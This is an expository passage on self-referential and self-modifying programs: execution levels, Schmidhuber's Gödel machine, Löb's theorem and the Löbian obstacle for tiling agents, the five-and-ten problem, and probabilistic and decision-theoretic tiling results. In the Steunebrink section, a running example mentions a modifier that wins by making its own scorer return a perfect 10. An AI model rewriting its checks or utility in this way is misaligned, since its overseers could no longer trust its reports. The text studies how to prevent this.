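The meta-helix keeps two versions of an object. Denker and colleagues instead keep one version and record whether the program is executing ordinary code or code that belongs to an extension. They worked in Squeak, a version of the programming language Smalltalk. Much of Squeak is itself written in Smalltalk and open to modification. Their example adds a beep to the operation that puts an item into a list, so that a programmer can hear when it runs. The whole system froze as soon as they installed this, because the sound software plays a beep by putting it into a list of active sounds, which triggers another beep.

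Their remedy gives each thread, or separate line of execution within a program, a numbered level. Ordinary code runs at level 0, and the programmer sets the beep to respond only to that level. When the program adds an item to a list, the system checks the level, raises it to 1 and starts the beep. The sound software then adds a sound to its own list, but this doesn't trigger a second beep because the level is now 1. When the beep code finishes, the level returns to 0.

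This prevents the loop without a special test in the sound software, but the programmer no longer hears list operations that the beep causes. To observe those, the programmer has to install another extension that responds to level 1. Denker and colleagues did this with a logger and found the line in the sound software that had caused the freeze. The programmer also has to specify a level to get this protection, because an extension without one responds at every level.

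With the extra checks, 100,000 calls to an extension that did nothing took 614 milliseconds instead of 34. The beeper took about 64% longer, and an extension that sent 1,000 messages per call took 6% longer. So the percentage slowdown depends mainly on how much work an extension does each time it runs.

The code that changes the level is itself written in Smalltalk, so it could trigger extensions too. To prevent this, Denker and colleagues gave it private copies of every library method it uses, although they had rejected copying as a general solution because copies waste space and become outdated. Unlike the meta-helix, their method doesn't hide extra slots, but it also doesn't require users to direct every operation to the right version of an object.

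### Execution levels for aspects

In aspect-oriented programming, a programmer can attach code to many places in a program at once. An aspect has a condition, called a pointcut, that selects events, and code, called advice, that runs whenever one of them occurs. *Execution Levels for Aspect-Oriented Programming* (Tanter, Figueroa and Tabareau, 2013) gives the example of an aspect that prints a message whenever an operation on a point runs. To print the point, the advice must convert it to text, which is also an operation on a point, so the advice runs again. A pointcut that selects only points inside a certain area can also trigger itself, because checking where a point is requires another operation on a point.

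Programmers usually deal with this by making the aspect ignore everything that happens while its advice is running. But advice can also wrap around an operation, printing a message and then letting the original operation proceed. That operation then runs inside the advice, so the aspect ignores any further operations it causes, including those it was supposed to report. This fix also fails if the advice leaves the printing to a separate timer thread, because the printing then happens after the advice has finished, when the aspect is no longer ignoring operations.

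Tanter and colleagues run the ordinary program at level 0 and run the aspect that observes it, including the aspect's pointcut, at level 1. The aspect doesn't see events at its own level, so it can't trigger itself. When the advice lets the original operation proceed, execution returns to level 0 until that operation finishes. For the timer thread, the programmer can use a function that always runs at the level where the program created it.

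Levels are separated automatically here, and the programmer has to explicitly make activity at one level visible at another. Suppose the aspect that reports on points also refreshes the display, and a second aspect combines refreshes that occur close together. The second aspect can't observe the refreshes that the first one makes at level 1. The programmer can move those refreshes to level 0 with an operator called "down", or use "up" to install another aspect that observes level 1. Tanter and colleagues prove that programs are free of aspect loops if they never shift levels explicitly. Loops can return when a programmer uses the operators, for instance to move the check on a point's location down to level 0.

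To find out how often programmers would need the operators, Tanter and colleagues read through 23 existing projects with 496 aspects. Ten of the projects had checks against loops, in a total of 68 aspects. They judged that all 496 aspects would work with the automatic levels and without those checks. In a textbook, 19 of 61 aspects had such checks, and only two of the 61 would have needed an explicit choice of level. This suggests that programmers would rarely need to override the automatic separation, although the researchers only read the code and didn't convert or run it. The textbook also has few examples with several aspects at once, which is where they expect programmers to need the operators most.

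### Unlimited reflection or limited scope

All of these designs let a program alter a fairly detailed account of its own operation. Maes calls this procedural reflection when the account is the program that implements the system. In the alternative, declarative reflection, the account consists of statements about the system, such as a limit on its running time, and the interpreter has to find a way to comply with them.

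Hickinbotham and Stepney, in *Bio-Reflective Architectures for Evolutionary Innovation* (2016), describe procedural reflection as one of two extremes with opposite drawbacks. It allows unlimited self-modification, but the part that monitors the program is itself a running program. A fully reflective system would have to monitor that part too, then the monitor of that monitor, and so on in an endless series of processes in which only the lowest does any useful work. Designers avoid this by representing only part of the system at each level and stopping after a few levels.

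This objection applies most clearly to a system that monitors every level all the time. In 3-Lisp the recursion is unlimited in principle, but the machine constructs a level only when a program steps up to it. The more practical problem, Maes notes, is that the same self-description must be clear enough to reason about and efficient enough to run, and these requirements often conflict.

In the declarative systems that Hickinbotham and Stepney describe, the interpreter stays outside the reflective part and supplies it with a fixed set of measurements. This greatly reduces the danger of infinite recursion, but the measurements show only what the program did, not how it did it. For example, the depot's score of 6 shows that four parcels went to the wrong bay, but not that rule 3 sent them there. A count of how often each rule applied would have shown that rule 7 never did, but someone would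 have had to decide in advance to collect it. It is also hard to tell from a fixed set of measurements that an important one is missing. Most reflective systems therefore combine the two approaches.

Hickinbotham and Stepney propose a third arrangement based on von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. They compare the constructor to an interpreter, the controller to a monitor and the tape to the program's code. The machine also has a copier, which procedural reflection lacks. With a copier, a system can build a modified successor that works independently and doesn't need another monitor above it. This seems to avoid the endless series of monitors, but also to lose the ability that 3-Lisp was designed to provide. A reflective procedure could supply a missing weight in the middle of a calculation, whereas a system that changes only its successors would have to finish that calculation without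 it.

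## How does the Gödel machine rewrite its own proof searcher?

In the line-counting error, EDIT replaced one of its own routines halfway through a patch without checking how this would affect the remaining steps. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design that can also replace its own modifier while it runs, but it must first prove that the replacement is worthwhile. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work on the limits of proof used formulas that refer to themselves.

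*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) compares its design with two earlier ones by Marcus Hutter that also search for proofs about programs. Hutter's designs have the best possible order of growth in running time. But this measure ignores constant overhead, which Schmidhuber puts at far more than 10^1000, and Hutter's proof searchers can't reduce that overhead because they are fixed. Schmidhuber therefore included the proof searcher in the software it can rewrite.

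### The solver, the searcher and the axioms

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share the computer's time. The solver deals with the environment and can be any existing problem-solving program, such as the depot's sorting rules. The searcher looks for a program, called switchprog, that would rewrite some or all of the software, and for a proof that running it would be useful. The searcher and switchprog are the modifier, and the proof requirement replaces SCORE.

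"Useful" refers to a utility function, u, that the designers supply. In Schmidhuber's main example, u is the total reward that the machine can expect from the current cycle t until its life ends at cycle T:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward in cycle t, and E is the expected value. A Gödel machine in the depot might get a reward of 1 for each parcel that reaches the right bay. SCORE tests ten parcels, but u would cover every parcel for the rest of the machine's life. A single direct measurement of u would take the rest of that life, so the machine has to predict u by proof.

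The proofs start from axioms stored in the software. The hardware axioms specify how each cycle changes the memory. One might state that if the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, contains n and no jump is due, it will contain n + 1 in the next cycle. Other axioms specify the resources each instruction uses, the reward for particular inputs, the designers' assumptions about the environment, and u. Others describe the initial contents of the memory, including the searcher's code. Schmidhuber sees no circularity in software containing its own description, because software can include a program that prints all of it, as a quine prints its own source code.

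The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which build proofs with a small set of instructions. One instruction adds an axiom to the proof, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. No instruction can insert an arbitrary line, so a finished proof can't contain an invalid step.

The searcher gives each technique running time in proportion to a probability P, which falls as the technique gets longer. In phase i, it runs the technique for 2^i × P steps and then undoes its effects on the working memory. Suppose there are two possible instructions, so that a technique of 10 instructions has a probability of 1/1,024. If the technique needs 1,000 steps to complete its proof, it will finish in phase 20, after at most about two million steps of searching. With a technique of 100 instructions, the search could take around 10^33 steps. The method still has the optimal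 order of growth, because the factor 1/P doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. A Gödel machine could reduce the search time by rewriting its searcher.

### The target theorem

The machine may run switchprog only if a proof ends in a target theorem, which has the form

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

The switchbit is a bit in memory that determines whether switchprog will run. The symbol ⊕ means taking the machine's state at time t₁ and setting this bit to the given value. In words, the machine's expected utility at t₁ is higher if it runs switchprog than if it keeps its present software and continues searching for other rewrites.

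A rewrite therefore has to produce better results than keeping the present software, including any rewrites that software would make later. Suppose the depot expects 10,000 more parcels and currently sorts 60% of them correctly. Rewrite A would raise this to 70% but delete the searcher. If the machine keeps searching, it will find a rewrite that achieves 90% after another 1,000 parcels. It would then sort 600 + 8,100 = 8,700 parcels correctly, compared with 7,000 under A, so the target theorem for A is false. If the better rewrite came only after 8,000 parcels, the machine would sort 4,800 + 1,800 = 6,600 correctly by waiting, and A would be worth making.

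A rewrite that raised the rate to 70% and kept the searcher would beat both A and waiting in either case, provided it didn't delay the search. It would also be easier to justify, since the machine wouldn't have to prove anything about how long the search would take. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that it should leave now and work out the details later. For this he relaxes the target theorem from > to ≥, which allows any change that provably won't make things worse.

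The proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a switchprog that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If running switchprog takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove that the change is worth the time, whatever the exact gain. The old searcher would prove the target theorem, switchprog would overwrite the slow subroutine, and the searcher could continue with the new one.

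The machine could also make larger changes, such as trying proof techniques in a different order or adding useful theorems to its axioms. It might delete the searcher if the best policy in its environment is to repeat one rewarding action forever.

### Why the theorem refers to a definite moment

Constructing a proof changes the machine's memory, and the proof is about that memory. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink, who later worked with Schmidhuber on building a Gödel machine, told Luke Muehlhauser that automated reasoning techniques commonly assume the data stay the same during reasoning. A theorem about the machine's "current" state would be out of date before the searcher finished proving it, so the target theorem refers to t₁, a definite cycle in the future. The states on the two sides of the inequality differ by only one bit, so the proof can leave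 much of the state unspecified.

This gives the machine a deadline. Suppose that at cycle 5,000,000 the searcher is working on a proof for t₁ = 6,000,000. When the proof is complete, an instruction called check tests whether its last line is a target theorem and whether there is still time to set the switchbit before t₁. If it is too late, the machine can't use the proof, even though it is correct, and the searcher needs a theorem with a later t₁. Otherwise, check sets the switchbit to 1, waits until cycle 6,000,000 has passed and starts switchprog. Only check can set the switchbit or start switchprog. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (Schmidhuber, 2005) specifies that switchprog, once started, may rewrite everything except the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs.

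A switchprog could still contain a mistake like the one in the depot's patch. But the hardware axioms describe what each of the switchprog's instructions does, including any it overwrites while running. If the mistake made switching worse than continuing, the target theorem would be false, so a machine with true axioms could not prove it.

The searcher also needs facts about the present, such as recent inputs. Another instruction reads part of the memory and adds a line to the proof stating what that part contained at a particular cycle. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts this instruction at cycle 7,770,000 and produces a statement about cycle 7,775,555, because preparing to read the memory and reading the clock take time.

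The instruction first checks whether reading a part of the machine would change that part, and if so it adds nothing. For instance, it can't read the instruction pointer, because the pointer changes with every step of the reading routine. 3-Lisp avoids this problem by describing each level from the level above, but the Gödel machine has no level above. The machine can sometimes deduce a value it can't read by analysing the code it is running, though Schmidhuber accepts that some values may be impossible to read or deduce.

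### One proof for all meta levels

Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine needs only one proof to rewrite its own proof searcher, without a second searcher to approve the rewrite or a third to approve changes to the second. All the meta levels are, in his words, "collapsed into one" because the utility of running switchprog includes everything that happens afterwards, such as the rewrites that the new searcher makes and the rewrites that those make possible. A proof that switching has higher utility therefore already takes these later rewrites into account.

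This removes the series of searchers but makes the proof harder. If switchprog replaces the searcher, the proof must establish something about the quality of the rewrites the new searcher will accept, and Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of a prover like its own. Schmidhuber's argument shows what a proof of the target theorem would cover, but it doesn't show that the machine can find such a proof.

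### What global optimality means

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function the designers can formalise, provided the axioms are consistent. According to the theorem, if the machine makes a rewrite after proving a target theorem, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof relies on the fact that waiting includes the chance to make every other rewrite the searcher might produce. If one of those were good enough to justify waiting, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber concludes that the searcher could not have proved it.

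The result follows almost directly from the wording of the target theorem and is weaker than "globally optimal" suggests. A rewrite that would sort every parcel correctly does not affect the comparison if the searcher would never find it. Two machines with different initial searchers could make different rewrites, both globally optimal in this sense.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove every true statement about arithmetic. The machine therefore has to ignore good rewrites whose value it can't prove, as well as those whose proofs are too long to find with limited time and memory. Schmidhuber acknowledges both limits but argues that they shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much either if no proof exists.

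A proof does not seem to be necessary for accepting a change, since programmers often accept one because it passes tests. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm worked in a similar way. It let a learning program modify itself and periodically undid the changes that had not led to faster reward. It could keep a useful change without a proof, although its only evidence was past results.

Consistent axioms can also be false. The statements in NOTES didn't contradict one another, but they led EDIT to change the wrong rule. If a Gödel machine's axioms misdescribe its hardware or the depot, it could make a harmful rewrite based on a valid proof. Schmidhuber notes that all physical hardware makes errors and suggests a version of the machine that reasons about its hardware using probabilities. That version would allow for random faults, but its designers would still have to get the probabilities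 roughly right.

The machine could correct some of its axioms only if it could prove from its existing axioms that the correction was useful. It may even rewrite u, but only if the change is better according to the present u. In *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the Gödel machine version of the introspective self-improvement program instead receives the axioms and u from outside as read-only data. If the program's own edits can't change that data, it is more restricted than Schmidhuber's machine, which stores both in the software it may rewrite.

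### Trying to build one

By 2011 Steunebrink and Schmidhuber had built a virtual machine, a program that acts as a computer for other programs, on which they meant to run a Gödel machine. In *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012), they used a continuation to represent a running program to a program that might change it. A continuation is a record of the remaining work, which 3-Lisp also makes available. Suppose a program has to do A, then test B, then do C or D depending on the result. Its continuation contains A and the choice between C and D, but there is no point in working out the details of C or D until the test is over.

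In their version, u evaluates a state together with a continuation. With slightly simplified notation, the target theorem becomes

u_e(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u_e(s, {run scheduler}),

where the scheduler is the program that alternates between the solver and the searcher. The wait that check used to carry out is now an explicit part of the plan that the machine evaluates.

The subscript e stands for the evaluating state, the state of the machine that makes the comparison. The definitions of utility and reward come from this state, not from the future state s that the machine is evaluating. Otherwise a rewrite could win by redefining utility, as EDIT did when it made SCORE return 10. The model of the environment comes from s, because the machine may have learned more by then.

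To experiment with such programs, Steunebrink developed Sleight, a system that translates programs from Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, into code for a virtual machine. These programs can inspect and change the virtual machine's internal registers, including all variables and the record of unfinished procedure calls. Sleight stores all code in variables, so a program can also read and change its own source code while it runs.

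Sleight divides a program's work into very small blocks and can interrupt it between any two of them. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that on an average desktop computer this gives a program about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself or another process. Inspection pauses the process by default. A program can also let the process resume and continue inspecting it, but may then detect changes caused by the inspection itself. Steunebrink considered it a solved technical problem to let a system inspect itself at any time.

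Sleight imitates 3-Lisp's infinite tower with a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, a technique from two earlier languages, Brown and Blond. The interpreter saves its current state on the stack when a program moves down a level, and takes a state off the stack and continues from it when the program moves up.

In explaining why he preferred one interpreter to many, Steunebrink objected that if there were always more internal state to inspect, the meaning of the machine's operations would be "unfounded or circular". He said that a practical tower must have a top, an interpreter whose state programs can't inspect. He came close to saying that anyone building such a system has to choose between interpreters that define one another in a circle and an interpreter that stays fixed, but he didn't say that every Gödel machine faces this choice.

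Sleight still seems to have a fixed interpreter. Programs can change the virtual machine's registers and easily cripple themselves, but according to Steunebrink they can't crash the virtual machine. This suggests that they can't rewrite its code either. For a Gödel machine running on Sleight, the virtual machine would then count as hardware, which the axioms describe but switchprog can't alter.

The proof searcher remained the main obstacle. To reason about itself, it would need a description of Sleight's rules of operation inside a program that runs on Sleight. Steunebrink was still working on that description in 2013. He mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible further obstacle, and he didn't know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that contains the prover and has limited resources.

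Steunebrink was not too optimistic that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for the results. He was also working with Thórisson on systems that grow from a small initial program, and thought people might have to test and correct these systems as they develop. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) also favours a gradual approach, in which a system continually adds and removes very small parts of itself instead of making large one-off rewrites. It reports that nobody had yet implemented a Gödel machine. Some later agents based on language models have borrowed the name, but *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) notes that practical systems of this kind test their changes empirically instead of proving them useful.

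## What does Löb's theorem prevent a system from concluding about itself?

Before a Gödel machine replaces its proof searcher, it has to prove something about the rewrites that the new searcher will make. The obvious argument is that the new searcher will make only rewrites it has proved useful, and that whatever it proves is true. But if the new searcher uses the same axioms as the old one, the machine can't prove the second part, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

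### The theorem and its proof

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that includes ordinary arithmetic. A proof is a string of symbols, and a number can encode any such string, so T can describe its own proofs. In particular, it can express the sentence "T proves P", which logicians write as □P. With ⊢ for "proves", Löb's theorem is

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

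By Löb's theorem, if a theory T proves "if T proves P, then P", it already proves P. Suppose P is "the depot will never lose a parcel". T can't prove "if T proves P, then P" unless it also proves P, even though the conditional sounds much more modest than P, since it covers only whether T would be right about this one question.

It follows that T can't prove every sentence of the form □P → P, which means that if T proves P, then P is true. If it could, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. When P is 0 = 1, □P → P means that T is consistent, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The sentences □P → P may still all be true, and someone using a stronger theory may be able to prove them, because Löb's theorem limits only what T can prove about itself.

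The proof uses three facts about provability, which the logic course notes *The Unprovability of Consistency* list for theories of this kind. First, if T proves A, then T proves □A. Second, T proves that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B. Third, T proves □A → □□A. The proof also needs a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's method for constructing such sentences is closely related to the one Kleene used to give programs access to their own text.

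| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | Construction of L |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → P) | A proof of L yields a proof of what L implies |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Line 2, and the fact about A → B |
| 4 | □L → □□L | The fact about □□A |
| 5 | □L → □P | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □P → P | The assumption of the theorem |
| 7 | □L → P | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | L | Lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □L | Line 8, since T proves □A whenever it proves A |
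| 10 | P | Lines 7 and 9 |

Real systems can search only for proofs up to some length, but Löb's theorem also has a version for reasoners with limited resources, which Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Write □ₖP for "T proves P in at most k symbols", and let φ(k) be a sentence about the number k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states the bounded theorem this way: if T proves □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all k above some number, then there is a threshold above which T proves φ(k) in at most k symbols.

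A bounded version of Löb's theorem can help programs cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program each cooperate only if they find a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other copy will cooperate. If such a proof exists, both copies find it and cooperate, so its conclusion is true. The bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists for every large enough k, so the copies cooperate.

### The five-and-ten problem

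The same reasoning can lead an agent to a bad choice. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 is better, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. We would expect the search to fail.

Let A be the amount the agent takes and U its payoff. The agent knows its own source code and the rule of the game, which is U = A. It counts the 5 as better if it can prove

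S: (A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

A proof of S can run like this:

1. Suppose the agent's search finds a proof of S.
2. Then A = 5, because the code makes the agent take the 5 in that case.
3. By the rule of the game U = 5, so "A = 5 → U = 5" is true.
4. Since A = 5, "A = 10" is false. In logic, a conditional whose first part is false is true whatever its second part, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is true.
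5. Both halves of S are true, so S is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 establish □S → S.
7. By Löb's theorem, T proves S.

If the agent searches far enough, it finds a proof of S and takes the 5. Because it doesn't take the 10, the claim that taking the 10 yields nothing is true, but only in the sense of line 4.

Every step of the proof is valid, but the agent misuses the result. It needs to know what would happen if it took the 10, and "A = 10 → U = 0" rules out only that it takes the 10 and gets a nonzero payoff. Taking the 5 is enough to rule that out. The proof is about a fixed program whose output is as settled as a digit of π, but the agent is still running that program, and its output depends on whether it finds the proof. The agent uses the implication as a reason to take the 5, although the implication is true only because the agent takes the 5.

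A system that decided about its own rewrites in this way could prove "if I install this rewrite, the depot will lose every parcel", reject the rewrite, and never find any evidence against the proof. The Gödel machine's target theorem seems to avoid this problem because it sets the switchbit to each value in turn in a description of the machine's state, regardless of which value the machine will choose. But changing the bit in only one machine is misleading if other copies of the same program are making the same choice, since their bits would change too.

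Another repair is the chicken rule, which requires an agent that proves A = 5 to take the 10. The rule relies on a distinction that a commenter draws in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, between proving A = 5 and actually taking the 5. Suppose the agent checks for proofs of A = 5 before it does anything else. Taking the 10 yields 10 by the rule of the game, but nothing according to S. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't take the 10, so a few extra lines turn any proof of S into a proof of A = 5. On finding that proof, the agent would take the 10, and T would prove both A = 5 and A = 10. This can't happen if T is consistent, so there is no proof of S for the agent to find, and it takes the 10.

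The chicken rule works by preventing the agent from proving which action it will take, which is a drawback for a system that needs to predict its own later changes. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, and the rule makes the agent carry out the first action it proves it won't take, however harmful. The rule also doesn't provide a general way to determine what would happen if the agent took a given action.

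The researcher Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that a conditional counts as a genuine prediction if its proof is much shorter than any proof that its first part is false. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs an agent that takes action 2. If the agent's theory were inconsistent, its proof search would succeed trivially, so it would take action 1, and its payoff would be 0. The conjecture therefore implies that taking action 1 would have yielded 0. This seems wrong, because the payoff of 0 depends on the theory being inconsistent, which the agent's choice can't affect.

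### Approving a successor

The agent in the five-and-ten problem reasons about its present choice, while *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examines an agent that must reason about its successor's choices. Tiling agents approve building agents very similar to themselves, with the same goals, so the pattern repeats across generations like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalise such agents runs into a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Löbian obstacle.

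Suppose that EDIT, the depot's modifier, carries out an action b only after T proves Safe(b), meaning that b won't lose any parcels. EDIT has written a successor, EDIT2, which searches for improvements more cleverly but uses the same theory and requires the same kind of proof. To install EDIT2, EDIT has to prove that everything EDIT2 does will be safe:

1. EDIT2 carries out b only if T proves Safe(b).
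2. If T proves Safe(b), then b is safe.
3. So whatever EDIT2 carries out is safe.

EDIT can prove line 1 by reading EDIT2's code, but it can't prove line 2, which has the form □P → P and must hold for every possible b. If T proved line 2 when b is "put every parcel in the incinerator", then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that incinerating the parcels is safe. A sound theory can't prove that, so EDIT can't prove line 2 for every b. The new search method doesn't cause this failure, since EDIT couldn't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

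EDIT could still approve EDIT2 by proving separately that each of EDIT2's future actions was safe. But it would have to know those actions in advance, and if it could work them all out, it would hardly need a cleverer successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopted the Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write in *Understanding Trust* that a tiling result must allow for a parent that can't predict what its successor will do and must rely on the successor's more abstract properties. Reasoning about a successor in this way is called Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, include it among the problems in designing highly reliable agents.

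### Weaker theories and endless postponement

One repair gives the successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₁ be a theory T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem stops a theory from proving its own reliability, but T₂ can prove the reliability of T₁ because T₂'s axioms state it. A parent that uses T₂ can therefore complete line 2 for a successor that uses T₁.

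The drawback is that each successor can prove less than its parent. A system with T₁ can approve a successor with T₀, which can't approve any successor by this method. A system that starts with T₁₀₀ is therefore limited to 100 generations of successors, even if none of the changes involves logic.

Logicians can also construct endless sequences of theories in which each theory trusts the next. If that trust covers every kind of statement, it creates a different problem, which is that a system can postpone a task forever. Suppose the depot's engineers ask EDIT to install a security update but set no deadline. On Monday, EDIT reasons that Tuesday's version will either install the update or first prove that a later version will. EDIT trusts whatever Tuesday's version proves, so it has proved that the depot will get the update even if EDIT does nothing on Monday, and it does nothing. Every later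 version reasons the same way about its successor, so the depot never gets the update.

This is the procrastination paradox. No version makes an inference that its theory forbids, and no amount of waiting contradicts the claim that the update will be installed later, so the theories can be consistent and still lead to a false conclusion. A deadline prevents the postponement, because the last version before it has no successor to rely on, but the system can then use the method only for a limited period. The paradox also depends on the goal. If the goal is that the depot never loses a parcel, any failure occurs at a particular moment, and later versions can't make up for it.

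### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) takes another approach to proof-based trust. In his example, a program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designers want every program in any chain of successors to accept the chocolate.

The natural definition is that a program is good if it accepts chocolate and accepts only good successors. Suppose the program accepts Y when T proves that Y is good. To accept itself, it would have to prove

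□good(Y) → good(Y)

for every Y, including programs that refuse chocolate. This is the Löbian obstacle again. Payor changes the definition so that a program is good\* if it accepts chocolate and T *proves* that each successor it accepts is good\*. If the program now accepts Y when T proves good\*(Y), it only has to prove

□good\*(Y) → □good\*(Y)

for every Y. Any statement implies itself, so the program can accept itself as its successor. It establishes that a proof will be available whenever a successor comes up, without having to establish in advance that all such proofs will be correct.

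This doesn't give the program trust in its own theory. To conclude that the whole chain will accept chocolate, we have to assume that T's theorems are true, which the program can't prove. The program also rejects a successor that accepts Y after proving only that a proof of good\*(Y) exists. To approve that successor, it would have to infer □good\*(Y) from □□good\*(Y), which is another step of the forbidden kind. Payor calls the repair brittle and specific to this problem, and he credits the basic idea to a suggestion that someone called Giles made 13 years earlier.

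### Trust in probabilities

All of these repairs rely on proof, which leaves no room for doubt. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But a system that assigns probabilities can still run into trouble when it reasons about itself. Let G be the sentence "this system gives G a probability below 70%", and suppose the system knows exactly what probability it gives G. If that probability is below 70%, the system knows that G is true and should give it 100%. If it is 70% or higher, the system knows that G is false and should give it 0%.

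In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a framework, now known as probabilistic reflection, that removes this contradiction by slightly limiting the system's self-knowledge. The system can know its own probabilities to any precision, but not exactly. It gives G a probability of 70% and is certain that this probability lies between 69.99% and 70.01%, but it doesn't know whether it is below 70%. Its self-description is accurate enough for any practical purpose. The framework shows that such self-knowledge is coherent, but Demski and colleagues point out that it is not computationally feasible, so it doesn't provide a way to build a system that has this self-knowledge.

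The introspective self-improvement program that recovers and simulates its own text avoids exact self-verification in a simpler way. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, it needs to trust its successor only approximately, and only over the T steps it simulates.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet had time to prove or refute. For example, it might give a probability of 1/10 to the statement that a certain distant digit of π is 7. It treats these probabilities as prices for bets and adjusts them so that no gambler with a simple and quickly computed strategy could keep making money at those prices. A computer can carry out this method, but far too slowly for practical use.

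Over time, a logical inductor comes to trust its future judgements. Roughly, as Payor explains in the discussion of his post, if the system is told that its future version will give a statement a probability of p, its present probability for that statement approaches p. If EDIT learned that tomorrow it would consider a rewrite 95% likely to be safe, it could then be about 95% confident today. This is a probabilistic version of the step that Löb's theorem blocks for proofs.

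But the guarantee holds only in the limit. Payor notes that the guarantee allows errors as long as they are finite in total, and Demski and colleagues add that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. A system that can rewrite itself might make an irreversible change during that early period.

### Tiling theorems for expected utility

Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations. This should remove one common reason for self-modification, since the agent already acts as it would have committed itself to act.

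In UDT 1.1, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation. If utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on its code, any policy that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one computation, never has to trust a later one, and so doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle.

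UDT 1.0 chooses a response to one observation at a time, which can cause coordination problems. Suppose someone has the agent choose between a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then has it choose again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects its other choice to be red will choose red. It could do better by changing itself to choose green both times, so any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to assume that such situations don't arise.

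The main theorem concerns an action that fixes one future response. Suppose that on Monday EDIT could hard-code the way Tuesday's version will deal with a jammed conveyor belt. The proof compares this with leaving the code alone:

1. Hard-coding a response is worth as much as leaving the code alone and having Tuesday's version choose that response anyway.
2. This can't be worth more than the best possible combination of an action on Monday and a response on Tuesday.
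3. EDIT expects that leaving Tuesday's response to its own decision procedure will turn out at least as well as that best combination.
4. So hard-coding has no advantage over the best action that leaves the code alone.

EDIT doesn't need to know which response Tuesday's version will choose, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. But line 3 combines several strong assumptions. Demski and colleagues say one of them almost violates the principle, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. EDIT must also be able to calculate expected values that depend on its own later expected-value calculations, which requires something like Christiano's framework.

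The theorem covers very few kinds of self-modification. Each change must fix exactly one response, force no further self-modification, and be certain to work. Such changes are more like editing a single rule in SOLVE than replacing EDIT, whereas the Löbian obstacle arose from replacing the modifier. Demski and colleagues expect that this restriction could be relaxed considerably, but not removed. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

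*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript, claims to extend the theorem to agents that don't know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Its main result is that, under certain conditions, the advantage such an agent sees in self-modification approaches zero on average as the agent learns. The manuscript shows no sign of peer review, so the result is best regarded as provisional. Even if it is correct, it only limits the average over time, so the agent could still occasionally prefer a bad modification, and a single bad modification could be enough to ruin the agent.

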